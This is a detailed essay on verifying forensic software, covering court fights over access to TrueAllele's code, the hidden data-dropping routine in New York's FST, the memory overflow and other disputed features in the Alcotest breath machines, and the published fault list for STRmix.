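The participants in these experiments searched finished programs for faults, but in industries where a failure could kill someone, checking starts much earlier. IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers verification and validation from a system's first requirements to its maintenance. It defines four integrity levels, based on how serious the consequences of a failure would be and how likely they are, and requires more checks at higher levels.

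The standard also defines independence for such checking. The checkers should not have developed the system, and should form their own understanding of the problem it is meant to solve. They should report to separate managers, who decide what to examine and when. Their budget should be outside the developer's control, so that the developer cannot stop an inquiry by cutting its funding. Independence matters partly because programmers tend to overlook their own mistakes, as writers do when proofreading their own work, and colleagues with the same training may overlook them too.

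An expert hired by a defendant is also independent of the developer, but usually arrives years after the programmers wrote the code and examines one version of it for one case. An independent verification team can ask for a clearer requirement before anyone writes the code, and can make sure the developer repairs faults. The expert can do neither, and usually needs a court order to see the code. The expert also works for someone who benefits if the program is faulty, which is a motive to search hard but also a reason for a court to check whether the faults matter.

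According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), software for aircraft and medical equipment must go through independent verification and validation, but DNA software does not have to. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer and the defence expert in *Pickett*, told the court that forensic DNA analysis had no formal standards of its own for developing and validating such software. The International Society for Forensic Genetics had suggested adapting the general industry standards and referred to the four integrity levels. If a developer has not had its software independently verified, a defence expert may be the first outsider to compare the code with the method.

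### The argument over TrueAllele's code

Police arrested Corey Pickett in April 2017 after two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. Analysts using ordinary DNA methods linked him to the mask but could not interpret the samples from the revolver, while the TrueAllele software linked him to both.

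TrueAllele was new to New Jersey's courts, so the trial judge held a hearing on whether the relevant scientists generally accepted it as reliable. Mark Perlin, who invented the program and co-founded Cybergenetics, the company that owns it, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code. The judge refused in June 2020, and Pickett appealed.

The prosecution relied on validation studies and on rulings by 18 courts that had already turned down similar requests. The state's attorney general argued that the law required general acceptance, not infallibility. The New Jersey Appellate Division replied that none of those courts had considered whether the code correctly carried out its method. The judges thought those courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony, on studies in which he or his company had taken part, and on one another's rulings.

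The prosecution's stronger argument was that the guidelines for validating DNA software call for testing and do not require anyone to read the code. The judges accepted this, and also that testing had first exposed the known errors in STRmix, a rival program. But they gave more weight to FST, another program, where reading the code had been crucial to finding faults. They concluded that the defence should be able to examine TrueAllele's code, but did not find that it had similar faults.

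Heimdahl and Matthews, who also argued for access in Pickett's case, were virtually certain that the program had flaws. The Markup reported that they estimated an average of six flaws per 1,000 lines of software. At that rate, the program's 170,000 lines would contain about 1,000 flaws. But the estimate is for software in general, and it does not show how many of the flaws, if any, would change a likelihood ratio.

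Perlin argued that a full review was impractical because one person, reading ten lines an hour, would need eight and a half years to read the code. Finifter worked much faster, covering between 302 and 1,605 lines an hour. He and Wagner cite an estimate of 100 to 200 for a meticulous inspection, although they could not tell what it was based on. At that rate, TrueAllele would take one person roughly five to ten months of full-time work. Dense mathematical code may well take longer to review than a website, but a reviewer can start with the routines that compute the ratio. The judges used Perlin's estimate against the prosecution, reasoning that if the code was that hard to read, a supervised viewing could not be enough.

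Cybergenetics had offered a supervised viewing, in which the expert would look at the code on an isolated computer, under video surveillance, and take notes only by hand. Any breach of the agreement would carry an automatic $1 million penalty. Adams objected that he could not compile or run the code, and that a ban on email would stop him from consulting biologists and statisticians. According to The Markup, the defence teams in *Pickett* and in a similar federal case in Pennsylvania learned that they would get the code on a read-only iPad, again with only pen and paper for notes.

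Under these terms, a reviewer can compare a published formula with the lines that implement it, and might notice a wrong sign or a missing term. But the reviewer cannot build the program, confirm its version, run an analyser on it, follow the defendant's sample through it, or measure the effect of a correction. Taking notes by hand also makes any finding harder to prove, because one miscopied character can change what the code does.

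In February 2021 the Appellate Division ordered the prosecution to hand over the program's source code, requirements, design documents, test records, bug reports and change logs. A defendant in New Jersey must show a particular need for such material. Judges consider whether the request has a rational basis (including support from expert testimony), how specific it is, and how the court can protect the company's secrets, and they may also weigh anything unusual about the case. The Appellate Division left the exact terms of inspection to the trial court, but criticised the automatic penalty and the restriction to handwritten notes.

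The Markup reported that by March 2021 the defence teams in both cases had won an electronic copy that they could run and test themselves. This made the rest of a full review possible, but the experts had not yet reported their findings. They also had to work under confidentiality orders, so other defendants whose cases involved the same program would not automatically learn of any fault the experts found.

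## Faults that code review found in DNA and breath-test software

The experts in *Pickett* had to keep their findings confidential, but the findings of other code reviews are public. In New York, a defence expert discovered that the city's own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), was leaving out some of the evidence. In New Jersey, two teams examined the code of the Alcotest 7110, a machine that police use to measure alcohol in drivers' breath, and the state's Supreme Court decided which of the resulting complaints mattered.

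### The validation of FST

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, whose laboratory tests DNA for criminal cases, developed FST in 2010. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory validated the program. Staff prepared 439 mixtures of DNA from two or three known people, in varying amounts and proportions. Some of the DNA came from blood and cheek swabs, and some from objects that several people had handled, such as a computer mouse. The laboratory compared each mixture with its true contributors and with 1,246 people who had not contributed, making more than half a million comparisons in total. FST wrongly favoured a non-contributor in 0.03% of the study's analyses. A New York State commission approved the program based on this study.

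FST went into use in April 2011, and the laboratory withdrew it almost immediately. Craig O'Connor, an assistant director there, later explained that the program had produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is impossible because probabilities cannot be negative. He gave this explanation in a case later decided on appeal, *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat* (Geiger, 2022), and attributed the error to unrelated maintenance. The laboratory changed the code, ran a performance check and brought FST back in June 2011. It did not repeat the validation study or report the change to the state commission.

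The laboratory used FST in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. For more than five years it refused to let defence experts examine the code, even under a court order requiring the experts to keep the code secret.

### A second program that disagreed

Lawyers at the Legal Aid Society, New York City's main public defender, had doubts about FST long before any expert could read its code. Richard Torres, an attorney there, writes that state judges would not order the laboratory to share the code. His colleague Clinton Hughes therefore set out to write an open program, reQBT, to do the same calculations. He recruited college interns with backgrounds in mathematics and computer science, and ran the program on data from the validation study, which the laboratory had handed over on paper in 2012 after litigation. reQBT gave the same answer as FST in many cases but not in all,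 and when the team rechecked its own code, it could not find the reason for the differences.

This black-box check gave the lawyers good reason to suspect a fault, but they could not tell which of the two programs was wrong.

Torres regards the later code review as confirmation that FST was at fault, but he does not show that the fault it uncovered caused the disagreements. The programmers introduced that fault after validation, so it cannot have caused the disagreements if Hughes compared reQBT with the results that the laboratory had recorded during validation. Laboratory employees eventually conceded that a code change had affected FST's calculations, but Torres says this may have been a different change from the one that introduced the fault.

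### The routine that dropped data

In late 2016 federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the source code to the defence in a criminal case. The defence hired Nathan Adams, who later testified in *Pickett*. He found a routine called CheckFrequencyForRemoval that contradicted what the laboratory had said about FST in sworn testimony and peer-reviewed articles. At first a court order prevented him from disclosing the details. In 2017, after the news organisation ProPublica and a Yale University legal clinic asked for access, the judge unsealed the code and the experts' findings, and ProPublica published them. Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* reports that the experts had also criticised careless programming in general.

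FST used 15 places on the genome. At each one, the routine added up the population frequencies of all the alleles found in the sample. If the total reached 0.97 in any of four reference populations, FST left that place out of the calculation without notifying the user. For example, a three-person mixture might show five alleles at one place, with frequencies of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.08. These add up to 0.98, so FST would drop the place.

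A place like this is usually weak evidence, because most people's alleles are among those in the sample. With a total of 0.97, the chance that both of a random person's alleles are among them is 0.97², or about 94%. But the other 6% have at least one allele that the sample lacks, which may be good evidence that they did not contribute. Since FST multiplied the ratios from all the places, dropping one had the same effect as setting its ratio to 1. Dropping a place where a defendant's ratio was 0.05 made the overall ratio 20 times larger, while dropping one where it was 2 halved the overall ratio.

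The frequencies of all the alleles at one location in the genome should never add up to more than 1, but in practice they can, for instance because laboratories give very rare alleles a minimum frequency. A program that subtracts the total from 1 to find how common all the other alleles are would then get a negative number, which may be how FST produced a negative likelihood ratio. According to *When Trusted Black Boxes Don't Agree* (Matthews, Northup and colleagues, 2020), the developers knew that FST was giving impossible answers and responded by dropping the data that triggered them.

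The validation study could not have exposed the routine, because the laboratory had finished the study before it added the routine.

### Measuring the effect

Adams had shown that the routine could remove evidence helpful to a defendant, but not how often it changed a result. To find out, Matthews and colleagues ran two versions of the published program, one with the routine and one with it switched off, on the 439 validation mixtures. The researchers had an interest in the outcome, since they included Adams, Hughes and another Legal Aid Society lawyer. But the results were less damaging to FST than the defence might have hoped.

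FST dropped at least one place in 104 of the mixtures, or 24%. The researchers compared all 439 mixtures with their known contributors. They then chose 40 of the affected mixtures and compared each with 700 people who had not contributed. They also recorded whether the verbal label that the laboratory attached to each ratio would change. The laboratory called ratios of 1 to 10 "limited" support, 10 to 100 "moderate", 100 to 1,000 "strong" and anything higher "very strong", with a matching scale for ratios below 1. (On this scale, the ratio of 4,143 that the US Department of Justice would call moderate support is very strong.)

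| | Known contributors | Non-contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,245 | 28,000 |
| Label moved towards exclusion | 24 | 73 |
| Label moved towards inclusion | 12 | 43 |
| Ratio fell from above 1 to below 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Ratio rose from below 1 to above 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ratio on the wrong side of 1, routine off | 255 | 23 |
| Ratio on the wrong side of 1, routine on | 257 | 23 |

One further non-contributor went from a ratio of exactly 1 to a ratio above it.

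The routine moved labels in both directions, but more often towards exclusion, which favours the defendant. The *Pickett* judges had written that FST was overestimating the likelihood of guilt, and Geiger later quoted them with approval. These figures do not support that claim as a general description, though it may still have been true for particular defendants, such as someone whose label moved from "moderate" to "strong".

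Most of the ratios were so far from 1 that losing one place did not change the label. The label changed much more often among weak results. When at least one version gave a ratio between 0.001 and 1,000, it changed in 17.5% of comparisons for contributors and 39% for non-contributors. A jury is also most likely to be undecided about the DNA when the result is weak.

The last two rows of the table show why even a repeat of the validation study might have missed the fault. If the laboratory had counted only how often FST gave a result on the wrong side of 1, it would have found the same number of false inclusions with the routine as without it. Matthews and colleagues found a false-inclusion rate of 0.08% in their sample, compared with 0.03% in the original study. The routine cannot explain the difference, because the rate was the same with it switched off. But they picked only mixtures in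 which FST dropped a place, and these probably contain more alleles and are harder to interpret.

A simpler check would have worked without anyone reading the code. The laboratory had the old and new versions of FST, and could have run the same mixtures through each and compared the ratios one by one. Defence experts could not do this because they had neither version.

Comparing FST with other people's programs would have been less informative, because a difference in results would not have pointed to a hidden routine in FST. In *When Trusted Black Boxes Don't Agree*, Matthews and colleagues ran the validation mixtures through FST and two open programs, LRmix and EuroForMix. The average ratios differed between all three. Matching settings such as the assumed drop-out rate greatly reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

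Switching off the routine only imitates the original version of FST, whose code the laboratory has not released. The mixtures came from a validation study, so the number of real cases in which the routine changed a label is unknown.

### The laboratory's reply and the *Rochat* appeal

In a June 2017 affidavit, Eugene Lien, an assistant director of the laboratory, said that the change did not need the state commission's approval because it "did not affect the methodology of the program". That December, the commission's DNA subcommittee, which had reviewed more than 1,700 pages of documents, concluded that the performance checks had been adequate and that FST did not need a new validation study.

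The unchanged error counts give this position some support. But the laboratory had described a method that used all 15 places, and FST used fewer for about a quarter of the validation mixtures. Changing which data enter the calculation changes the method, even if the error rate stays the same.

The code review later played a part in overturning a murder conviction. A New Jersey jury had found Daniel Rochat guilty of killing Barbara Vernieri. Investigators had swabbed the kitchen sink of a condominium that Rochat used, and FST analysed one of the samples, a mixture of DNA from two people. FST calculated that the mixture was 71.2 million times more probable if Vernieri had contributed to it than if she had not. It also calculated that the mixture was 575 times more probable if the other contributor was a stranger than if it was Rochat.

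In 2022, Geiger and two other judges reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial. They held that the prosecution had not shown that the relevant scientists generally accepted either FST or the laboratory's technique for testing very small amounts of DNA. No one outside the laboratory used FST, and the DNA subcommittee's approval was not enough. Geiger cited the hidden routine, as described in *Pickett*, but the judges did not find that it had affected Rochat's sample. The decision is therefore evidence that the routine damaged FST's credibility in court, but not that it produced a wrong result in this case.

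Some of the defence's objections in *Rochat* did not depend on the code. Eli Shapiro, who had trained scientists at the laboratory, argued that it had set FST's drop-out rates too low by using clean, high-quality samples, whereas crime-scene DNA is often degraded. He based this on summaries of the validation study, and such outside-the-box access was what he needed to identify this kind of defect.

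### What testing had shown about the Alcotest

Before every test, the Alcotest 7110 measures a control vapour with an alcohol concentration of 0.10%. It proceeds only if the reading is between 0.095% and 0.105%.

*State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (Hoens, 2008) describes the rest of the procedure. A driver gives two breaths, and the machine measures each with both infrared light and a fuel cell, in which alcohol produces a small electric current. If the four readings agree closely enough, the machine reports the lowest, cut to two decimal places, so that 0.089% becomes 0.08%. If they do not, the driver gives a third breath. In New Jersey, a driver with a result of 0.08% or more is guilty without further proof.

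Twenty drivers challenged the Alcotest, a breath-test machine made by Draeger. Draeger at first refused to disclose the source code, so the evidence that Michael Patrick King, a retired judge, heard over four months included tests with known samples but no review of the code. He concluded in February 2007 that the Alcotest was generally reliable. Draeger then asked to join the case, and the New Jersey Supreme Court sent the case back to King so that experts could examine the code. Draeger and the drivers each hired a software company. The two companies reached different conclusions, and King heard ten more days of testimony.

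### One fault that could change a result

Bruce Geller, an expert for Draeger, found the most serious fault. When a driver gave a third breath, the machine had six readings to process, but the programmer had set aside memory for only four. The extra readings overflowed into memory the program was using for something else and altered the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. If that reading was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead.

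Suppose a driver's readings are 0.102 and 0.103 for the first breath, 0.081 and 0.079 for the second, and 0.083 and 0.082 for the third, with the infrared reading first each time. The first breath's readings are much higher than the other two breaths', so the machine should use only the second and third breaths. It should then take the lowest reading, 0.079, and truncate it to 0.07, which is below the legal limit. Because of the fault, the machine would instead take 0.081 and report 0.08.

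A laboratory that tests the machine with a steady vapour will not find this fault, because steady readings never trigger a third sample. But a black-box tester who varied the concentration could have found it. The printed report shows all six readings correctly, so anyone who works out the result by hand could in principle see the error. Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer who had made the mistake, gave the court a formula for that calculation.

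The number of drivers affected is unknown. Hoens estimated that up to 5% of drivers might ordinarily need a third test, and the fault matters only for those whose second fuel-cell reading is the lowest. But third tests had become very rare in New Jersey because the state had loosened how closely the readings had to agree.

The court had long required two breath tests to agree to within 0.01 percentage points. In an earlier case, a trial judge misstated the standard and accidentally doubled the allowed difference. The state noticed the mistake but still had Draeger reprogram the machine to use the wider range. Comparing the code with the state's instructions would not have revealed the error, because the code did what the state had asked for. Testimony revealed the doubling, and data from two versions of the software showed that it had almost eliminated third tests. The court refused to accept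 results outside the stricter range.

### Calculations the court accepted

Fuel cells react more slowly as they age. The Alcotest collects data for only a limited time, so an old cell's reading is too low. If the control test shows this, the software raises the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the difference between it and the infrared reading. For example, if the infrared reading was 0.083, a fuel-cell reading of 0.079 could become 0.080, which would change the driver's result from 0.07% to 0.08%.

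Neither independent expert who reviewed the code had recognised this calculation. The court learned of it from Shaffer, near the end of his testimony. An auditor with the complete code can evidently miss a calculation that its programmer can explain in a few minutes. The drivers argued that there might be other hidden adjustments, and that Draeger had falsely advertised the two measurements as independent. The court agreed that the adjustment undercut the advertising, but accepted it as a partial correction of a reading that would otherwise be too low. It relied partly on black-box evidence that the machine measured known samples accurately and that the fuel-cell reading was often higher than the infrared one, which would not happen if the software were just raising it to match.

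The review also revealed that the machine averaged its first two infrared readings, then averaged that result with the third, and so on. The last reading therefore counted for half of the result, the one before it for a quarter, and earlier ones for less. The drivers objected that this was not a true average, but the court accepted the method because the last part of a breath comes from deepest in the lungs and best reflects the alcohol in the blood.

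Reviewers also found that Draeger had switched off a function that shut the machine down after a catastrophic error. Most of the experts thought such an error would leave the machine stuck in an endless loop. One thought the machine might print a wrong result but could not explain how. The court ordered Draeger to switch the function back on but saw no reason to doubt existing results.

An expert for the drivers claimed to have found thousands of programming errors and said that the code followed no recognisable design standard. The court treated these as matters of style because nobody had shown that any of them affected a result. It held that only the memory overflow could make the machine print an incorrect result.

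### What the court ordered

The court allowed prosecutors to use the Alcotest, subject to conditions. In every pending case with three breath samples, the state had to recalculate the result with a corrected version of Shaffer's formula. In every pending case with two samples, it had to check that the readings agreed to within 0.005 percentage points or 5% of their average, whichever was greater. The court gave an example with readings of 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084. Their average is 0.086, so the permitted range is 0.081 to 0.091, and the reading of 0.080 makes the test invalid.

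The court required Draeger to correct the overflow and the permitted range in future software, and police to recalibrate the machines every six months instead of once a year. It also ordered that only the manufacturer be able to change the code, that each report show the software version, and that the state give the public specific notice of any proposed change. New York had no such rules when it altered FST.

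Later summaries of this review are more one-sided than the opinion. Police1's *Report from NJ Supreme Court appointed special master confirms scientific reliability* includes a statement from Draeger that an independent company had validated the software. The New Jersey Appellate Division wrote in *Pickett* that outside analysis had revealed "significant source code errors". The Supreme Court found a single error that could change a result and left the machine in use.

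### An unfinished review of the Alcotest 9510

Draeger later replaced the 7110 with the Alcotest 9510, which uses the same two kinds of measurement. Accurso reports in *The Clash Between Closed-Source Forensic Tools and the Confrontation Clause* that in 2015 a defendant in Washington State won access to the 9510's source code under a protective order. Two software engineers hired by the defence, Falcon Momot and Robert Walker, said in a preliminary report that the code failed to account for relevant variables and could produce an inflated reading under some conditions. They also said that the machine could record a result when it was too warm to operate properly, without indicating this on the printout.

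Techdirt's *Researchers Find Breathalyzers To Be Just More Faulty Cop Tech* attributes part of the problem to the default settings that police used. If so, the faults may have varied between states, since they can choose different settings for the same software.

Momot and Walker presented their report, though not the code, at a conference for defence lawyers. Draeger accused them of violating the protective order, which the company said limited use of the code to that case. They withdrew under threat of legal action and left the review unfinished. Jason Lantz, the lawyer who had hired them, said Draeger was misreading the order. The company's reply, as Accurso quotes it, concerns the secrecy of the code and does not address the alleged faults.

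The report is therefore weak evidence that the 9510 gave anyone a wrong result. Matthews and colleagues corrected FST's code and reran test data, but the engineers did not get that far with the 9510, so the size and frequency of any error are unknown. Breath temperature is one of the factors that Accurso mentions. The court in *Chun* had considered whether the 7110 needed a sensor for it and found little evidence that one would make results more accurate. The 7110 is a different model, though, and a finished review of the 9510 might have supported either side.

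### Whether testing would have been enough

Intoximeters, a rival manufacturer, has refused to disclose its code even under a protective order. Its lawyer, Wilbur Tomlinson, called source code "a red herring" and argued that testing the instrument should reveal any fault that could produce a wrong result. The right black-box test would have exposed the Alcotest's memory overflow, as Tomlinson's argument implies, but four months of hearings without the code had not exposed it. A tester is unlikely to try the right combination of six readings without knowing about the limit at four.

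Minnesota judge Andrew Pearson gave another reason for disclosure in a 2019 order. Nobody can retest a driver's breath on a different machine, so examining the code matters more than it would for a sample the police had kept.

Some faults can be found from a machine's internal records, without its source code. Accurso describes a Minnesota driver whose reported alcohol level was 0.160%, just enough to lengthen her licence suspension from 90 days to a year. She obtained a printout of the machine's 158 sensor samples, which showed a value of 0.159878767% that the machine had rounded up. Her lawyers needed this data log to discover the rounding.

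The table below sets out each fault or disputed feature in these systems.

| Fault or disputed feature | Kind | How it came to light | Could black-box testing have found it? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FST: negative ratio | Impossible output | The laboratory noticed it in use | Yes | Number of results affected unknown |
| FST: dropped data | Departure from the published method; unvalidated change | Adams read the code | Partly: comparing old and new versions would have shown altered ratios, but not the cause | Labels changed in 36 of 1,245 comparisons with contributors and 116 of 28,000 with non-contributors; effect in real cases unknown |
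| Alcotest 7110: memory overflow | Fault under rare conditions | Draeger's expert examined the code | Yes, with a third breath and the lowest reading in the right position | Reports the next-lowest reading; number of drivers affected unknown |
| Alcotest 7110: doubled range | Wrong requirement | Testimony and data from two software versions | Yes, with samples that differ by a known amount | Third tests almost disappeared; number of wrong results unknown |
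| Alcotest 7110: fuel-cell adjustment | Undisclosed calculation, which the court accepted | The programmer's testimony, after both code reviewers had missed it | Possibly, with an aged fuel cell | Adds up to a quarter of the gap between the two readings; effect on verdicts unknown |
| Alcotest 7110: weighted infrared readings | Disputed method, which the court accepted | Code review | Possibly, with a concentration that changes during the sample | Unknown |
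| Alcotest 7110: disabled error detection | Missing safeguard | Code review | Only if the tester could cause a catastrophic error | Unknown; no wrong result shown |
| Alcotest 9510: inflated readings | Alleged failure to account for relevant variables | Preliminary code review | Probably, if the tester varied the right conditions | Unknown |
| Alcotest 9510: results when too warm | Alleged missing warning | Preliminary code review | Yes, by running an overheated machine | Unknown |
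| Minnesota breath tester: rounding | Result rounded up to a legal threshold | Printout of sensor data | Yes, with a sample just below the threshold | About 0.0001 percentage points in one case; number of other cases unknown |

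## How to read a code review that finds no fault

Reviewers of FST and the Alcotest found faults that could change a result. Defence experts have also read the code of STRmix, the most widely used DNA-mixture program in the United States, but none has publicly demonstrated such a fault. STRmix did have some, and its developers publish a list of them. Comparing that list with the reviews helps show how far to trust a review that finds no fault.

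### Fifteen faults in STRmix

STRmix comes from two government institutes, the Institute of Environmental Science and Research (ESR) in New Zealand and Forensic Science South Australia. The program starts with a random guess about which alleles each contributor had, how much DNA each person left and how badly it had degraded. It works out what peaks this would produce, compares them with the real ones, changes the guess slightly and repeats the comparison. It runs eight of these searches, called chains, side by side. Combinations of alleles that explain the peaks well come up more often and receive more weight, and STRmix calculates the likelihood ratio from these weights.

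As of May 2024, STRmix's developers had listed 15 coding faults that affected the likelihood ratio. In the table, a stray allele is one that contamination added to the sample.

| No. | Versions | Fault | Effect on the ratio, according to the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before 1.08 | Error in coding a formula | Extremely small |
| 2 | Before 2.0.6 | Error in a rare set of circumstances | Changed its size, but never turned an inclusion into an exclusion |
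| 3 | 2.3 to 2.4.04 | Wrong expected peak heights where several alleles had dropped out | Very slightly too low |
| 4 | 1.0 to 2.4.05 | Errors in modelling stray alleles and some copying artefacts, in database searches and estimates of uncertainty | None detected in trials |
| 5a | Before 2.4.08 | Error when several contributors had alleles missing at the same place | Usually less than tenfold |
| 5b | Before 2.4.08 | Error in handling stray alleles when listing possible combinations | Usually less than tenfold |
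| 5c | Before 2.4.08 | Wrong allele frequency in searches for relatives | Mostly less than tenfold |
| 6 | Before 2.3.07 | Same starting value for random numbers in every run begun between midnight and 1 a.m. | Not stated |
| 7 | 2.0 to 2.6 | A peak entered twice in the input file could count as two stray alleles | Changed in very specific circumstances; size not stated |
| 8 | 2.6.0 and 2.6.1 | No rescaling of the weights when the named person's alleles had dropped out | Size not stated in the list |
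| 9 | 2.6.0 to 2.6.2 | Settings could change unexpectedly | At worst, used the wrong correction for shared ancestry |
| 10 | 2.3.07 | Program sorted contributors' DNA amounts but not their degradation values | Failed to separate some contributors clearly |
| 11 | 2.0, and 2.4 to 2.7.0 | Step count could exceed the largest number the program could store | Usually an error message; otherwise typically too low, and could exclude a true contributor |
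| 12 | 2.6.0 to 2.8.0 | Miscount of steps in the function for an uncertain number of contributors | Less than the normal variation between runs |
| 13 | 2.10 | Ratio could depend on whether the program calculated it during or after the separation of the mixture | Size not stated |

Some of these faults look easier to find by reading than by testing. For example, STRmix used to calculate the starting value for its random numbers by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second. In the first hour after midnight the hour is zero, so the product is zero, which presumably explains fault 6. Someone reading that line might notice the problem at once, but tests run only during office hours would miss it.

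Fault 11 is an overflow like the one in the Alcotest. Programmers had corrected it in the 2.3 series, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient. A reviewer who found no such overflow in version 2.3 would have been right, but the finding would not have applied to version 2.4.

### Who found them

The list identifies a finder for only two of the faults. An outside laboratory found fault 1 by repeating calculations by hand, and Queensland's health department raised a case that led to the discovery of fault 2. In a rebuttal to criticism, STRmix (2021) gave totals for the 14 faults known by then:

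| How the fault came to light | Found by the STRmix team | Found by users |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual result in use | 1 | 2 |
| Parallel calculation | 8 | 3 |
| Independent code review | 0 | 0 |

In a parallel calculation, someone works out the program's intermediate results separately and compares them with those the program reports. Steven Myers of the California Department of Justice found three faults in STRmix by reproducing its calculations in an Excel spreadsheet, according to *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Lemieux, 2025), a ruling on whether a murder jury could hear STRmix evidence.

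Lemieux also writes that testing with known DNA samples had revealed every fault to date. Elsewhere, he records testimony by John Buckleton, one of the developers, that users had found every fault. The developers' own figures support neither statement, since parallel calculation revealed 11 of the 14 faults and the STRmix team itself found nine of the 14.

A parallel calculation provides some of the correct values to check the software against, so it can expose a plausible but wrong likelihood ratio, which a test with known DNA usually cannot. But the checker needs the equations and the intermediate results, which a black-box tester would not have. People therefore found most of STRmix's known faults with something closer to grey-box access, without having to start from the code.

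In a brief filed in *Pickett*, the New Jersey case about TrueAllele's code, Heimdahl and Matthews named STRmix among programs whose flaws had often gone undiscovered until a court case led to a review of the code. In its own brief, the American Civil Liberties Union credited independent researchers with discovering fault 2. STRmix's developers replied that no code review had found any of the faults, and that laboratory analysts had noticed fault 2 during ordinary use. The fault list is consistent with their reply, and the *Pickett* judges accepted that testing had exposed STRmix's errors.

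Some briefs also said that fault 2 had produced wrong results in 60 criminal cases in Queensland. According to the developers, it affected only some of the 60. The laboratory reissued 24 statements, all before the cases came to court. Some of the ratios in those statements stayed the same because Australian laboratories don't report ratios above 100 billion. A search of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found 22 in which the fault had occurred.

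Adams, who found the hidden routine in FST, reviewed STRmix's code in 2014 under a court order that prevented him from revealing its contents. A court in Washington State later wrote that he had identified potential issues that "negatively affected the functioning of the software". The developers point out that his testimony did not include those words. In the passage they quote, he says the code taught him important things about how STRmix functions that he could not have learned from any other source. Outsiders cannot tell whether he found a fault that he could not describe or only details missing from the manual.

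### The developers' case for testing

Taylor, Bright and Buckleton, three STRmix developers, wrote *A “Source” of Error* (2017) in reply to a law review article that had called for open source code. They argue that it is almost impossible to notice a subtle error just by looking at code. In their experience, someone first notices that an output differs from an expected value, often one calculated by hand, and programmers then search the relevant code for the cause. They agree that experts should be able to inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement, but they consider outputs that show every step of a calculation even more important.

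Taylor and colleagues also argue that critics should consider the size of an error. A program that crashes does not give a court a wrong number, and a probability above 1 is obviously wrong. The remaining errors are harder to notice, but Taylor's group considers them minor if they change the ratio less than the normal variation between runs. That standard is reasonable for fault 12 but less reassuring for faults 5a to 5c, because an error just under tenfold could still make evidence look considerably stronger or weaker than it is.

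*What can forensic probabilistic genotyping software developers learn*, a later paper by the developers, Buckleton, Curran and colleagues (2021), calls empirical testing "the primary method for detecting software faults". It examines four well-known failures outside forensic science and concludes that testing could have helped with two, the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft and a flaw in Kerberos, a security program from MIT. It concludes that testing could not have helped with the other two, the Therac-25 radiation machine and the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, both of which killed people. The developers' own examples therefore suggest that testing is not enough for every kind of failure. They also recommend redundancy, openness between developers and users, and realistic deadlines.

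Paul Martin, a software engineer who testified for the defence in *Caneiro*, objected that software testing should catch errors before users do. Testing before release missed all 14 known faults, although the developers can answer that their own team later found most of them, often while validating a newer version. The developers acknowledge that they had not specifically tested the circumstances that caused fault 2 because they thought them unlikely.

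The totals also reflect how much effort went into each method. Laboratories have tested STRmix for years, while the developers count only three code inspections in their rebuttal. Testing would probably have found more faults even if an hour of reading code turned up as many as an hour of testing.

The amount of testing is easy to overestimate. Lemieux cites a study that pooled tests from 31 laboratories and made about 20 million comparisons between 2,825 mixtures and people who had not contributed to them, or around 7,000 per mixture. STRmix can separate a mixture once and reuse the result for every comparison, so for a fault in the separation, such as fault 10, the number of independent tests is closer to 2,825 than to 20 million. By the rule of three, 2,825 tests without a failure exclude, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 940.

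Fault 2 occurred in roughly 1 in 900 cases from South Australia and New Zealand. If a study of 2,825 mixtures resembled those cases, it would contain about three examples. But the fault never turned an inclusion into an exclusion, so researchers who checked only whether each ratio was above or below 1 could count all three as correct.

### Two reviews in *State v. Caneiro*

Prosecutors accused Paul Caneiro of murdering his brother, his brother's wife and their two children in Colts Neck, New Jersey, in 2018. Two laboratories had analysed DNA from the case with different versions of STRmix, 2.5.11 and 2.8.0. The defence asked Judge Lemieux to exclude the results, and he heard twelve days of testimony and argument.

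Adams reviewed version 2.5.11 for the defence over three days in November 2022. On the first day he found he could not build a working program from the code. He asked for more documents and received them that afternoon, but he still lacked a licence file. Without it, he could not run the program, follow the samples through it, or confirm that he had the same version as the laboratory.

Adams said he had told ESR's lawyers about the problem, but their records contradicted him. Lemieux blamed Adams, noting that he had not tried again in the eight months before he submitted his report. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender argued that the review was limited whoever was at fault. Fault could affect how much a judge trusts Adams as a witness, but not what his review can show about the code.

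Martin reviewed both versions. He called the code "quite good" and professionally written. But he had skimmed most of it and read only certain parts in detail, and he said that he was not "bug hunting". He would have liked to examine the program while it ran, but the defence had not hired him to do that.

Even so, Martin noticed that version 2.5.11 lacked SafeMath, a function in version 2.8.0 that checks whether a number is too large for the space the program has set aside for it. He worried that the programmers of version 2.5.11 had not allowed for such errors. His concern was justified, because fault 11 is an error of this kind and the developers list version 2.5.11 among the versions affected.

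The defence conceded that its experts had found no bugs in either version. But according to the developers' list, version 2.5.11 also contained fault 7, and version 2.8.0 contained fault 12. These faults were already public, so the defence presumably meant that its experts had found nothing new. A version can therefore have known faults even when the experts who review it report none. The faults do not show that any result in the case was wrong, since the developers describe faults 7 and 11 as rare and the effect of fault 12 as marginal.

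Heimdahl, who had co-written one of the *Pickett* briefs, also testified. He had examined only the documentation and concluded from its weaknesses that STRmix must contain errors. Lemieux gave that conclusion little weight. The developers' own list is better evidence that undiscovered faults may remain.

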